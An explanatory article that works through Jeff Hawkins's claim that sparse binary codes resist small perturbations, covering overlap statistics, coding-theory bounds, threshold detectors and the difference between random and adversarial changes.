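# Why sparse binary codes are said to resist small perturbations: overlap, Hamming distance and classifier margins

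## What is a sparse binary code, and what does the argument claim?

A sparse binary code is a long list of zeros and ones in which only a few entries are ones. Neuroscientists use such codes as a simplified picture of the cerebral cortex, where only a small share of neurons fire at any moment. Some machine-learning researchers build artificial neural networks with the same property, partly in the hope that these will be harder to fool. The argument is that two sparse codes picked at random have almost no ones in common, so it should take many changes to make one look like the other.

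Jeff Hawkins gave a short, widely heard version of this argument in 2019. He founded Numenta, a Californian company that studies the neocortex and tries to apply its principles to machine learning. Hawkins starts with premises about random lists of zeros and ones and draws a conclusion about trained classifiers, the programs that put a label such as "monkey" on a picture. Getting from the premises to the conclusion takes several steps, which are easier to check on a code small enough to write out.

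### A code with three active units

A code might have twelve positions, or units, of which three are active, meaning they have the value one. In the usual notation, n = 12 and w = 3. Here are two such codes.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

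The overlap of two codes is the number of units active in both. A and B share only unit 5, so their overlap is 1. The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two codes differ, here four (units 2, 4, 10 and 12). When both codes have w active units, the two numbers are tied together:

Hamming distance = 2 × (w − overlap)

For A and B that gives 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. When w is fixed, overlap and Hamming distance can each be calculated from the other. The choice between them matters when the codes have different numbers of active units, as when a detector stores only part of a pattern. Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, use overlap rather than Hamming distance because some of the properties they want hold only for overlap.

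A flip changes one unit from zero to one or from one to zero. A swap turns one active unit off and one inactive unit on, so it takes two flips and leaves w unchanged. Two swaps turn A into B: one turns unit 2 off and unit 4 on, and the other turns unit 10 off and unit 12 on. Anyone who claims that a certain number of units "must change" needs to specify flips or swaps, because the number of flips is twice the number of swaps.

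A dense code, by contrast, is a binary vector in which about half the units are ones. Sparsity reduces capacity somewhat. Of the 4,096 binary vectors of length twelve, only 220 have exactly three ones. The loss hardly matters at realistic sizes. Ahmad and Hawkins count 2.37 × 10^84 different codes for 2,048 units with 40 active, which is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. For 10,000 units with 200 active, the example used from here on, the same formula gives roughly 10^424.

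The simplest device for recognising codes is a detector that stores one code and responds to any code whose overlap with it reaches a match threshold, θ. Suppose a detector stores A and has θ = 2. It still responds when one of A's three active units is missing, and it does not respond to B. But 28 of the 220 possible codes reach the threshold (A itself and 27 others), so about one random code in eight sets the detector off. A response to an unrelated code that happens to reach θ is called a false match. Lowering θ makes the detector more tolerant of damage but also more prone to false matches, and with only twelve units, even a little tolerance brings many false matches.

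### From codes to a classifier

An encoder is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a sound, into a code. One way to build an encoder is top-k selection, also known as k-winners-take-all. A layer of the network computes how strongly the input drives each unit, keeps the k most strongly driven units and sets the rest to zero. Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, built networks from such layers. The selected units in their networks keep their graded values, so the codes are not strictly binary, but the pattern of which units are selected is binary.

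The readout is the classifier that takes the encoder's code and returns a label. Ahmad and Scheinkman use an ordinary linear layer. For each label, it multiplies each unit's value by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. The twelve-unit example can use a simpler readout that counts the code's overlap with A and with B, and returns "B" only if the overlap with B is larger.

This rule splits the possible codes into those labeled "A" and those labeled "B", separated by the decision boundary. The margin of a point is the smallest change, in some stated measure of distance, that moves it across this boundary. For code A the margin is three flips, because flipping any two of units 2, 4, 10 and 12 produces only a tie, and flipping a third changes the label to "B". Measured in swaps, the margin is two. A picture also has a margin in terms of its pixels, and the number of flips in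 the code does not by itself determine the size of that margin.

The effect of a perturbation also depends on whether it is random or targeted. Random corruption, such as sensor noise or the death of a neuron, is not aimed at any goal. In a targeted change, an adversary picks the alterations that will make the classifier err. If three of the twelve units in code A flip at random, there are 220 equally likely choices of which three, and only four of those choices change the label, a chance of one in 55. An adversary who knows the readout can flip the same number of units and always change the label, by picking one of those four choices.

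An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered in this second way, usually so slightly that a person sees nothing wrong. Ahmad and Scheinkman say that one of the central problems behind their work is that small perturbations can dramatically change a network's output.

### Hawkins's version

Jeff Hawkins made his argument about an hour and twenty minutes into episode 25 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He began with the brain, saying that in a block of 10,000 neurons perhaps 2 per cent are active at a time, and that what the block represents depends on which 200 they are. No single cell matters much, and the brain keeps working even though neurons die and synapses fail all the time.

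Hawkins then turned to artificial networks and adversarial examples, pictures that look normal to a person but make a network label a monkey as an airplane. If one enforces sparse representations, he said, "many of these problems go away". He did not mention that adversarial changes are targeted, whereas the corruption from dying neurons is random.

Fridman was doubtful because it seemed to him that a representation should be more fragile when fewer neurons are involved. His doubt has some merit. In the twelve-unit code, losing one active unit removes a third of the active units, and Ahmad and Hawkins had themselves conceded in 2015 that sizes such as 64 units with three active are too small for the benefits to appear. Hawkins replied that he had not proposed a handful of cells, and that 200 is a lot. His codes are sparse because only a small proportion of cells are active, though the absolute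 number can still be large.

He then offered a geometric intuition. A classifier divides a high-dimensional space into regions A and B, and points near the boundary are fragile because a small move takes them across it. Two random sets of 200 cells out of 10,000 share only four cells on average. He said one can draw millions of such sets without finding one that overlaps by more than a few. Moving one, two or four cells is therefore not enough to make one representation look like another, and he said, "I have to move 100 cells."

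Moving a cell here most naturally means a swap, so 100 moves are 200 flips. Hawkins gave no derivation for the figure of 100, which is half the number of active cells. He was answering a request for an intuition. A little earlier he had said that Numenta had already shown some results, but moments later he said it did not yet know whether this first step from brain theory into machine learning would work well. It seems fair to treat the passage as a sketch by someone who believed the idea and had only begun to test it.

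### Where the idea comes from

Pentti Kanerva set out this geometry before Numenta existed, in his 1988 book *Sparse Distributed Memory*, a mathematical model of human long-term memory. Hawkins credits the book with teaching him how to think about high-dimensional spaces. Kanerva (1992) writes in *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* that when binary vectors have hundreds of dimensions, any point is relatively far from most of the space and from the other points that represent something. A memory can therefore hold a concept with "considerable slop" before confusing it with another.

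In a demonstration with 256-bit words, Kanerva stored nine copies of a pattern, each with 20 per cent noise, and then used a tenth noisy copy as the cue. The memory returned a relatively clean version of the pattern, and when he fed that version back in, it returned a nearly noise-free one. The vectors in his basic model are dense, with zeros and ones equally likely. "Sparse" in his title refers to the storage locations, of which there might be a million scattered among 2^1,000 possible addresses.

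Subutai Ahmad and Hawkins, his colleague at Numenta, worked out the corresponding mathematics for sparse codes. Their 2015 paper openly draws on Kanerva's intuitions and derives the probability of a false match from n, w and θ. *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?* (Ahmad and Hawkins, 2016) gives a fuller treatment, with examples close in size to the one on the podcast (10,000 cells, 300 of them active). The detector in the 2016 paper is a short stretch of dendrite, the branching part of a neuron that receives signals, and it responds when enough of its synapses are active together. The paper gives formulas for two kinds of error: an unrelated pattern sets off the detector, or random noise makes it miss its own pattern. Neither formula covers an adversary who chooses which cells to change.

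Ahmad and Scheinkman applied the same counting argument to deep networks and tested their networks by adding noise to the inputs. Their paper is probably the recent one that Hawkins mentioned to Fridman.

### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Random sparse codes barely overlap.
2. So many units must change to turn one code into another.
3. So a classifier that reads the codes has a wide margin.
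4. So small changes to the input cannot fool it.

Steps 1 and 2 are mathematics. Their results follow from n, w and a rule for drawing the codes at random, so no experiment could overturn them. The only open question is whether the assumption of random codes fits the case at hand. A trained encoder does not draw its codes at random, and two pictures of similar animals may well share far more than four active units out of 200.

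Steps 3 and 4 are claims about trained systems, and they could be false even where the first two hold exactly. For instance, another readout for the twelve-unit example could return "A" whenever unit 2 is active and "B" otherwise. It would label both codes correctly, but a single flip at unit 2 would change the answer, even though the codes are still four flips apart. The distance between the codes limits how wide the margin can be, but the actual margin depends on the readout learned in training.

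Step 4 involves the encoder because someone who attacks an image classifier normally changes pixels and cannot set individual units of the code directly. The encoder determines how many units change as a result. If a faint change to a picture can swap 100 active units, a margin of 100 swaps does not protect against it.

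## How little do random sparse codes overlap?

Two random codes with 200 of 10,000 units active share four active units on average and almost never share 20 or more. Both figures come from counting how many codes have a given overlap with a fixed one. For the twelve-unit code, this count is short enough to do by hand.

### Counting codes by their overlap

Code A has active units 2, 5 and 10. If we draw a second code at random, each of the 220 possible codes is equally likely. A code that shares exactly one active unit with A must contain one of A's three active units (3 choices) and two of the nine units that are inactive in A (36 choices), so there are 3 × 36 = 108 such codes. The same reasoning gives 84 codes that share none, 27 that share two, and one (A itself) that shares all three, for a total of 220.

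For any n and w, the chance that a random code shares exactly b units with a fixed one is

P(overlap = b) = C(w, b) × C(n − w, w − b) / C(n, w)

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things out of x. The first factor counts the ways to pick the b shared units from the w units active in the fixed code. The second counts the ways to place the other w − b active units among the n − w positions where the fixed code has zeros. Any choice of the one kind can go with any choice of the other, so the formula multiplies them. C(n, w) is the number of all possible codes, and dividing by it turns the count into a probability.

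The overlap between two random codes follows the hypergeometric distribution, which is usually explained with an urn. The urn holds 10,000 balls, 200 of them white, and someone draws 200 balls without replacement. The white balls stand for the active units of the first code and the drawn balls for those of the second, so the number of white balls drawn is the overlap. Skala (2013) collected the standard results in *Hypergeometric tail inequalities* because he needed them for almost exactly this problem, counting the positions where two random bit strings both have a one.

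Each of the w active units in the first code has a w/n chance of being active in the second, so the mean overlap is w × w/n = w²/n. The variance, which measures the spread around that mean, is w²(n − w)² / (n²(n − 1)). For the twelve-unit code, the mean is 0.75. For 200 active units out of 10,000, the mean is 4 and the variance is 3.84, so the standard deviation is just under 2.

### Testing the "millions of samples"

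For codes of this size, the formula gives these chances. The last column shows how many codes to expect in a million random draws.

| Units shared with a given code | Chance for one random code | Expected number in a million |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.7% | 17,000 |
| 5 or more | 37% | 371,000 |
| 10 or more | 0.69% | 6,900 |
| 16 or more | 2.4 × 10^-6 | 2.4 |
| 20 or more | 2.8 × 10^-9 | 0.003 |
| 24 or more | 1.3 × 10^-12 | about 10^-6 |
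| 100 or more | 5 × 10^-125 | about 10^-119 |

Hawkins's "just a few" is too strong if taken literally for millions of samples. A random code shares four units with a given code on average, but more than a third of random codes share more than that. In a million draws, nearly 7,000 share at least ten, and the closest most likely shares 16.

He could also have meant that no two of the millions of codes overlap much. That is harder to satisfy, because a million codes form about 500 billion pairs, and any of those pairs could have a large overlap. In a set that size, the closest pair shares 23 units slightly more than half the time, and 24 in most other cases.

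Hawkins's conclusion still holds, though. Even a pair that shares 24 units differs in the other 176 active units of each code. The largest overlap also grows very slowly with the number of codes drawn. Among a million codes, the one nearest to a given code shares about 16 units with it, and among a billion, about 20. Hawkins could safely have put the overlap at "a couple of dozen" units.

Expected numbers like these are also upper limits on the chance that any such overlap occurs. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, a rule called the union bound. So the chance that any of a million random codes shares 20 or more units with a given code is at most 1,000,000 × 2.8 × 10^-9, or about 0.3 per cent. Among all 500 billion pairs, the chance that any pair shares 30 or more units is below one in 700,000. The rule applies even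 though overlaps between pairs from the same list are not fully independent.

In 2016, Ahmad and Hawkins used the union bound to estimate how many patterns a population of neurons could tell apart. They imagined a million stretches of dendrite, each with 30 synapses from cells in one stored pattern of 300 active cells out of 10,000. If 15 active synapses are enough for a response, the chance that a random pattern sets off any of the million stretches is about one in a billion.

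### A shortcut for the tail, and a shortcut to avoid

Calculating a tail probability exactly means adding up many terms made of enormous numbers, so people often use an upper bound instead. A standard one comes from the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, and Vašek Chvátal later stated it for the hypergeometric distribution. Write p = w/n for the density of the codes and q = k/w for the share of active units that k shared units represent. For q greater than p, the bound is

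P(overlap ≥ k) ≤ [ (p/q)^q × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))^(1 − q) ]^w

With k = 20, p is 0.02 and q is 0.1. The expression in square brackets is about 0.919, and raising it to the power of 200 gives 4.8 × 10^-8. That is 17 times the exact value of 2.8 × 10^-9, but it is still very small, and you can compute it on a pocket calculator.

George (2024), in *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited*, notes that people use a simpler version of the bound, e^(−2t²w) with t = q − p, far more often because it is easier to handle. For sparse codes, this version is nearly useless. It puts the chance of 20 or more shared units at up to 7.7 per cent, which is too high by a factor of about 27 million. It depends on the gap between q and p but not on how small p itself is, so it must also hold for codes with half their units active, where chance fluctuations are much larger. George recommends Robert Serfling's refinement,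 which accounts for the finite number of units, but here it only lowers the figure to 7.3 per cent.

A simple bound can work well for sparse codes if it takes the mean into account. *Linear Set Reconciliation with $O(d)$ Additive Redundancy* (2026) gives a short proof of a bound that uses only the mean and the number of shared units. For a mean of 4 and an overlap of 20, the bound is 9 × 10^-8, about twice Chvátal's figure.

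### What happens at other sizes

Chvátal's bound also shows the effect of size. If n and w grow together, so that the density stays at 2 per cent, and the overlap considered stays at a tenth of the active units, then the expression in brackets stays at 0.919 and only the exponent w changes. Doubling the size of the code therefore squares the bound, and the exact probabilities shrink in much the same way.

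| Units (n) | Active units (w) | Mean overlap | Chance of sharing at least a tenth of the active units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.4 | 5.8% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 2 | 2.5 × 10^-5 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 4 | 2.8 × 10^-9 |
| 20,000 | 400 | 8 | 4.8 × 10^-17 |

All five rows have the same density, so low density alone cannot explain the difference between 18 per cent and 4.8 × 10^-17. The number of active units must also be large.

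A small average overlap is poor evidence that a large collection of codes is well separated, as codes with ten active units out of 500 show. Their mean overlap is only 0.2, and 82 per cent of random codes share no active units with a given one, whereas most pairs in the larger code share a few. But in a million draws, the code closest to a given one probably shares four of its ten active units, and the closest pair shares seven of ten. In the larger code, the corresponding figures are 16 and about 24 out of 200.

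Ahmad and Hawkins make the same point with the number of units fixed at 1,024. If four units are active, a random code shares at least half of them with a given code about once in 14,587 draws. With 20 active, the chance falls below one in 10^13.

Raising the density, by contrast, makes unrelated codes overlap more. With 2,000 of 10,000 units active, the mean overlap is 400 and the standard deviation is 16, so nearly every pair shares between 350 and 450 units. The mean is now a fifth of the active units instead of a fiftieth, so two unrelated codes look somewhat alike. They are practically certain to share at least a tenth of their active units, which was rare at the lower density.

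When half the units are active, random codes can overlap enough for a detector to respond. Ahmad and Scheinkman stored random codes with 24 active units, counted 12 or more shared units as a match, and tested them against other random codes. When half the units in the test codes were active, the match rate stayed high regardless of the total number of units, because each of the 24 stored units had an even chance of being active in the test code. The mean overlap is therefore 12, the number needed for a match, and about 58 per cent of random test codes reach it.

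### Could designed codes do better?

Random codes give only probabilistic limits on overlap, and an engineer might prefer a guarantee. Coding theorists study constant-weight codes, which are lists of binary vectors that all have the same number of ones. They use "code" for the whole list and "codeword" for each vector in it. Their central question is how long such a list can be if no two vectors share more than a given number of ones.

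Selmer Johnson found one of the classical answers. Suppose a list contains M vectors, each with w ones, and no two of them share more than λ ones. Write the vectors under one another as the rows of a table with n columns. The table holds Mw ones, so a column contains Mw/n of them on average. A column with c ones contributes one shared unit to each of c(c − 1)/2 pairs of vectors. Adding this up over all columns gives the total overlap of all pairs, and the total is smallest when the ones are spread evenly over the columns. That sets a minimum for the total overlap. The rule that no pair may share more than λ units sets a maximum, λM(M − 1)/2. The minimum can't exceed the maximum, and solving for M gives

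M ≤ n(w − λ) / (w² − nλ), provided that w² is greater than nλ

*Johnson Type Bounds on Constant Dimension Codes* (Xia and Fu, 2007) states the same result in terms of Hamming distance. The result dates from the early decades of coding theory, but a theorem of Johnson's still gives the best known upper limit in some cases, according to *Improved Linear Programming Bounds on Sizes of Constant-Weight Codes* (2011).

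For vectors with 200 ones out of 10,000, the bound allows at most 50 entries in the list if no two vectors share a unit. Dividing the 10,000 units into 50 separate blocks of 200 reaches that limit. The limit rises to 66 if two vectors may share up to one unit, 99 for up to two, and 197 for up to three. At four, the denominator becomes zero and the bound no longer sets a limit.

Four is also w²/n, the mean overlap of random codes. The same argument shows that the average overlap between pairs in any long list, designed or random, can't be much below w²/n. For a million vectors it is at least 3.9998, compared with 4 for random codes. Designing the codes can therefore barely lower the average, and is useful only for reducing the overlap of the worst pairs.

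A lower bound that Vladimir Levenshtein obtained in 1971 shows how much choosing the vectors, instead of drawing them at random, can reduce their overlaps. *Exponential decay of intersection volume with applications on list-decodability* (2021) restates and improves this bound. The idea is to build the list greedily. You pick any vector, cross out every vector that shares more than 20 units with it, pick another from those left, and continue until none remain. Each pick crosses out at most 4.5 × 10^-10 of all vectors, the fraction that overlap a given one in 21 or more units, so the final list has at least about 2.2 billion entries.

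With the limit set at 16 shared units instead of 20, the same calculation guarantees about two million entries. A million vectors can therefore be chosen so that no pair shares more than 16 units, whereas the worst pair among a million random vectors shares 23 or 24. Checking the vectors for overlap thus lowers the worst case by only seven or eight units out of 200. The 2021 paper improves Levenshtein's bound by a factor proportional to n, but the tails are so steep that even a list thousands of times longer would lower the worst overlap by only a few more units.

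This is why random choice is good enough for Hawkins's purpose. He needs any two codes to be far apart, and it hardly matters whether the closest pair shares 16 units or 24. If the only requirement is that no two codes share half their active units, one could draw 10^62 codes at random and the chance that any pair breaks the rule would still be below one in four. A random code can also be drawn without checking the others, whereas the greedy method has to compare every candidate with all the vectors already on the list. This holds only if the codes really are random, and the codes a network learns may not be.

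## How many units must change before one code is mistaken for another?

Two typical codes in the running example share 4 of their 200 active units, so they differ at 2 × (200 − 4) = 392 positions. If the readout picks the stored code with the larger overlap, an adversary can make it mistake one code for the other by changing about half of these positions, or about 196.

### Half-way to the other code

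For a code A that could be mistaken for a code B, the most damaging swap turns off a unit active only in A and turns on a unit active only in B. Each such swap lowers the overlap with A by one and raises the overlap with B by one.

| Swaps toward B | Overlap with A | Overlap with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 4 |
| 50 | 150 | 54 |
| 98 | 102 | 102 |
| 99 | 101 | 103 |
| 196 | 4 | 200 |

After 98 swaps the two overlaps are equal, and the 99th swap changes the answer to B. Hawkins's "100 cells" is almost certainly this halfway point, rounded.

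A tie takes at least 196 flips, because the gap between the two overlaps starts at 196 and each flip narrows it by at most one. An adversary could reach the tie by leaving all of A's units on and turning on 196 of B's, but the resulting code would have 396 active units, and an encoder that uses top-k selection never produces such a code.

If any two codewords differ in at least d positions, a decoder can recover from every pattern of fewer than d/2 errors. Coding theorists have known this limit since 1950. Alrabiah and Guruswami (2026), in *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels*, attribute the guarantee to Richard Hamming's model, in which errors are adversarial. The guarantee depends on the closest pair of codewords, and a typical pair is further apart.

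Among a million random codes, the closest pair shares 23 or 24 units. Turning one of these codes into the other changes the answer at the 89th swap. Most codes have no neighbour that close. An adversary who starts from an ordinary code and will accept any wrong answer would aim for the nearest other code, which shares about 16 units, and would need 93 swaps. With only one other code to aim for, the adversary would need 99 swaps.

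Research on memory uses the same midpoint. *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime* models a network that keeps storing new patterns, to study how long it can still recall an old one. In most of its calculations, a memory counts as lost once the recalled pattern is half as far from the target as a random pattern would be. For 10,000 units with 2 per cent active, that is 196 wrong positions. The paper also notes that a fixed number of wrong units does more damage when fewer units are active. With 20 active units out of 1,000, also a density of 2 per cent, ten swaps are enough for the memory to count as lost.

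### Damage without a target

Random corruption does not push a code toward any particular rival. Suppose each swap turns off a randomly chosen active unit of A and turns on a random unit outside A. The overlap with A still falls by one per swap, but the overlap with B stays the same on average. Replacing 100 of the 200 active units removes about two of the four units shared with B and adds about two others from B. The damaged code then shares 100 units with A and still only about four with B, whereas 100 targeted swaps would have been enough for it to be mistaken for B.

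Random damage causes a mistake only when the overlap with A falls to a level that unrelated codes reach by chance. With a million other codes on the list, that level is about 16.

| Active units replaced at random | Units still shared with A | Chance that one of a million other codes matches at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 20 | 0.3% |
| 182 | 18 | 9% |
| 184 | 16 | 91% |

About 180 of the 200 active units can therefore change at random before confusion becomes likely, roughly twice the number that an adversary needs.

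The contrast between random and adversarial flips is even greater if noise can flip any unit, because nearly all units are inactive. An adversary can make the code equally close to A and B with 196 flips. If the same number of flips is random, only about four turn off active units. The other 192 turn on inactive units, about four of which belong to B, so the result shares roughly 196 units with A and 8 with B.

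Most of this gap has little to do with sparsity. Alrabiah and Guruswami stress that tolerating random errors is not the same as tolerating adversarial ones, because a decoder that nearly always corrects a given number of random errors can still fail on a few rare patterns with the same number of errors. No family of binary codes, whatever its density, can correct adversarial flips in a quarter of the positions if its size grows exponentially with length, but some such families can reliably correct random flips at any error rate below one half. *Two Theorems in List Decoding* (Rudra and Uurtamo, 2010) proves that codes over a large enough alphabet can correct about twice as many random errors as worst-case errors. The theorem does not cover binary codes, so the similar factor of two here is only a parallel.

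It also matters whether units go silent or take wrong values. If neurons die and no other units turn on in their place, every unit still active belongs to A, so another code can tie with A only if it contains all of them. With five of the 200 left, the chance that at least one of a million other codes contains all five is 0.3 per cent. Coding theory similarly distinguishes errors from erasures, which are positions known to be unreadable. According to *Weight distribution bounds to relate minimum distance, list decoding, and symmetric channel* (2026), a code whose words differ in at least a fraction δ of their positions can tolerate worst-case errors in about δ/2 of the positions, but worst-case erasures in about δ.

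Cell death, which Hawkins says the brain tolerates, is the mildest kind of damage. The figure of 100 cells applies to the harder case, and it is the right one to use for adversarial examples.

### Recognition by threshold

All these counts assume a readout that compares the input with every stored code. In Ahmad and Hawkins's analysis, each threshold detector operates independently and checks only the s units it has stored from its own pattern. Other units do not affect it, even when they are active by mistake.

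Besides false matches, a detector can make missed matches, in which it fails to respond to a damaged copy of its own pattern. If w of the n units are active in a random pattern, the chance of a false match is

P(false match) = the sum, for b from θ to s, of C(s, b) × C(n − s, w − b) / C(n, w)

This is the overlap formula again, with the s stored units in place of a whole code.

For a missed match, imagine an urn that holds only the w active units of the detector's own pattern, s of them marked as stored. Noise removes v units at random. The detector fails if the noise removes more than s − θ marked ones:

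P(missed match) = the sum, for b from s − θ + 1 to s, of C(s, b) × C(w − s, v − b) / C(w, v)

If v is no larger than s − θ, the detector cannot fail, because even the worst choice leaves θ stored units active.

A detector can store just a sample of its pattern's active units, which Ahmad and Hawkins call subsampling. In these three examples of theirs from 2015, the detector stores half of the active units and responds when half of the stored ones are active.

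| Units (n) | Active units (w) | Stored units (s) | Threshold (θ) | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 in 3,142 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 2,048 | 40 | 20 | 10 | below 1 in 10^12 |

Ahmad and Hawkins (2016) describe a detector that stores 30 of the 300 active cells in a population of 10,000. They give the chance of a false match as about one in 10^12 at a threshold of θ = 12, but their formula gives 2.3 × 10^-11, or one in 44 billion. The published figure fits a threshold of 13. They put the chance of a missed match below one in 10^7 when noise affects 60 of the 300 active cells, which is consistent with the formula's result of about 4 × 10^-8. The detector misses a match only if the noise removes at least 19 of its 30 stored cells, and on average it removes six.

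*Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* (Hawkins and Ahmad, 2016) applies the same false-match formula to a population of 200,000 cells with 2,000 active. If a dendrite has ten synapses and needs all ten to be active, the chance of a false match is 9.8 × 10^-21. With 20 synapses and θ still at 10, the dendrite can recognise its pattern even if half of the 20 cells it connects to change. The paper gives the chance of a false match as 1.6 × 10^-18, but the formula gives 1.65 × 10^-15, about a thousand times more. The corrected chance is still negligible, so the error doesn't weaken the paper's case that false matches with random patterns are rare.

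Ahmad and Hawkins tested the formulas by simulating smaller detectors. They ran 100 million random comparisons for each combination of sizes in the false-match test and ten million trials per point for missed matches. The observed rates lay almost exactly on the predicted curves.

They also used the false-match formula to estimate what threshold a real dendrite should have. They varied the population from 10,000 to 200,000 cells, the activity from 0.5 to 3 per cent and the number of synapses from 20 to 50. With a threshold of nine or more, the median error fell below one in a billion, and raising the threshold beyond 15 or 20 brought little further improvement. Measured thresholds lie between 8 and 20. The agreement is biologically interesting, but the calculation covers only false matches caused by random activity.

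### Several patterns in one detector

A stretch of dendrite can hold a few hundred synapses, far more than it needs for one pattern. Ahmad and Hawkins therefore consider a detector that stores a sample of units from each of several patterns together, without recording which pattern each unit came from. They call the ability to do this reliably the union property. In vector terms, the stored set is the Boolean OR of the samples, so it contains every unit that appears in at least one of them.

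Adding a pattern never causes a missed match for the older ones, since all their stored units are still there. But it makes false matches more likely, because the detector responds the same way to 15 active units whether they all belong to one pattern or eight belong to one and seven to another.

In the 2016 example, 100 of 20,000 cells are active, the detector stores 25 units from each pattern, and the match threshold θ is 15. Ahmad and Hawkins calculate that a detector with ten patterns gives a false match less than once in 10^11 random inputs. The same formula can be used to calculate how quickly the chance of a false match rises as patterns are added.

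| Patterns in the detector | Stored units, on average | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 3 × 10^-29 |
| 10 | 249 | 1.7 × 10^-12 |
| 20 | 494 | 2.3 × 10^-8 |

Ten separate detectors with one pattern each would together have only about a 3 × 10^-28 chance of a false match. Mixing the patterns in one detector makes a false match so much more likely because there are about 10^17 times as many ways to choose 15 units from 249 as from 25.

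The 2015 paper gives a smaller example, with 1,024 units, 20 of them active in each pattern, and a detector that stores whole patterns and requires a perfect match. With 20 patterns stored, a random code falsely matches about once in 5.5 billion tries. With 40, more than half of the units belong to at least one stored pattern, and a random code falsely matches about once in 180,000 tries. With 20 patterns stored, lowering θ from 20 to 16 to tolerate noise makes a false match more than 100,000 times as likely.

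### What a lower threshold gives an adversary

Suppose an adversary knows which 30 units the detector in the 10,000-cell example stores. To stop the detector from firing, the adversary must turn off enough of those units to leave fewer than θ active, and to trigger it with an unrelated pattern, must turn on enough of them to reach θ. A random pattern contains 0.9 of the 30 on average, so the table assumes that one is already active.

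| Threshold (θ) | Chance of a false match | Chance of a missed match with 60 of 300 cells lost at random | Chosen units to turn off to silence the detector | Chosen units to turn on to trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.4 × 10^-7 | 2 × 10^-11 | 22 | 8 |
| 12 | 2.3 × 10^-11 | 4 × 10^-8 | 19 | 11 |
| 15 | 1.0 × 10^-15 | 1.7 × 10^-5 | 16 | 14 |
| 18 | 1.5 × 10^-20 | 0.18% | 13 | 17 |

Lowering θ by one lets the detector still fire after losing one more stored unit, but it also lets an adversary trigger the detector with one fewer unit. The number of losses the detector can tolerate and the number of units needed to trigger it always add up to 30, so no threshold can make it hard both to silence and to trigger.

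Raising θ from 9 to 18 makes a random false match about ten trillion times rarer, while requiring an adversary to change only nine more units. A detector with an error rate of one in 10^20 is nearly perfectly secure against random patterns, but an adversary who can set units directly can defeat it with 17 well-chosen changes.

The number of units an adversary must change depends more on the size of the stored sample than on the threshold. A detector that stored all 300 active cells, with θ still at 40 per cent, would need 120 of them to respond. An unrelated pattern contains nine of them on average, so the adversary would have to turn on 111 units instead of 11. Storing only a tenth of the pattern therefore cuts the number of changes to about a tenth, even though the false-match rate stays tiny. In the population of 200,000 cells, where the dendrite has 20 synapses and a threshold of 10,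 about ten chosen cells are enough, although 2,000 are active at any moment.

Hawkins's figure of 100 cells therefore assumes that the readout uses the whole code. For 200 active units out of 10,000, a detector that stores all 200 and has θ = 100 gives results close to that figure. A typical unrelated code needs 96 swaps to trigger the detector, and the stored code must lose 101 active units before the detector stops responding. If a million codes are stored, each in its own detector, an unrelated code is about 84 swaps from triggering the nearest one.

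A population of small detectors can restore some of the lost protection. Ahmad and Hawkins note that the brain uses many neurons together to classify a pattern, so a few false matches need not produce a wrong answer. *How Dendrites Affect Online Recognition Memory* applies this idea in a memory model with two thresholds. One sets how much activity makes a dendrite fire, and the other sets how many dendrites must fire before the network recognises a pattern. The number of dendrites that fire for an untrained pattern roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. If 0.1 dendrites fire by chance on average and recognition requires five, the network wrongly recognises an untrained pattern about 8 times in 100 million.

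Requiring several detectors to agree also increases the number of units an adversary must change, provided that the detectors sample different units. Ten detectors with 30 units each could cover all 300 active cells of a pattern. If each has θ = 12 and five of them must respond, the adversary has to turn on about 55 units instead of 11. If all ten store the same 30 units, 11 changes still trigger all of them.

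## Does the protection come from sparsity or from high dimension?

Random dense codes are further apart than random sparse codes of the same length. Two random codes with 5,000 of 10,000 units active differ at about 5,000 positions, give or take 50, so an adversary needs about 2,500 flips to reach the halfway point between them. With 200 active units, the adversary needs about 196. By Hamming distance alone, the dense code withstands almost 13 times as many flips, which counts against the argument for sparsity.

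The mean overlap of two random codes is w²/n, so their mean Hamming distance is

2w × (1 − w/n)

The table varies n and w separately.

| Units (n) | Active units (w) | Mean distance | Flips to the halfway point | Halfway point in swaps, as a share of active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 320 | 160 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 392 | 196 | 49% |
| 100,000 | 200 | 399 | 200 | 50% |
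| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 900 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 25% |

The 400-unit code is dense. Adding silent units makes it both sparser and longer, but this can at most double the distance, and most of the gain occurs by n = 1,000. Turning on more of the 10,000 units increases the distance much more. So the number of flips an adversary needs depends mainly on how many units are active. Sparsity helps only if we count changes as a share of the active units, as in the last column.

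### Kanerva's dense vectors

Kanerva, whose book Hawkins credits, makes the best-known case for dense codes. His *Hyperdimensional Computing* (2009) uses 10,000-bit vectors in which each bit is equally likely to be zero or one. Fewer than one in a billion of all such vectors lie within 4,700 bits of a given vector. More than a third of a vector's bits can therefore change at random, and the result will still almost certainly be closer to the original than to any unrelated vector.

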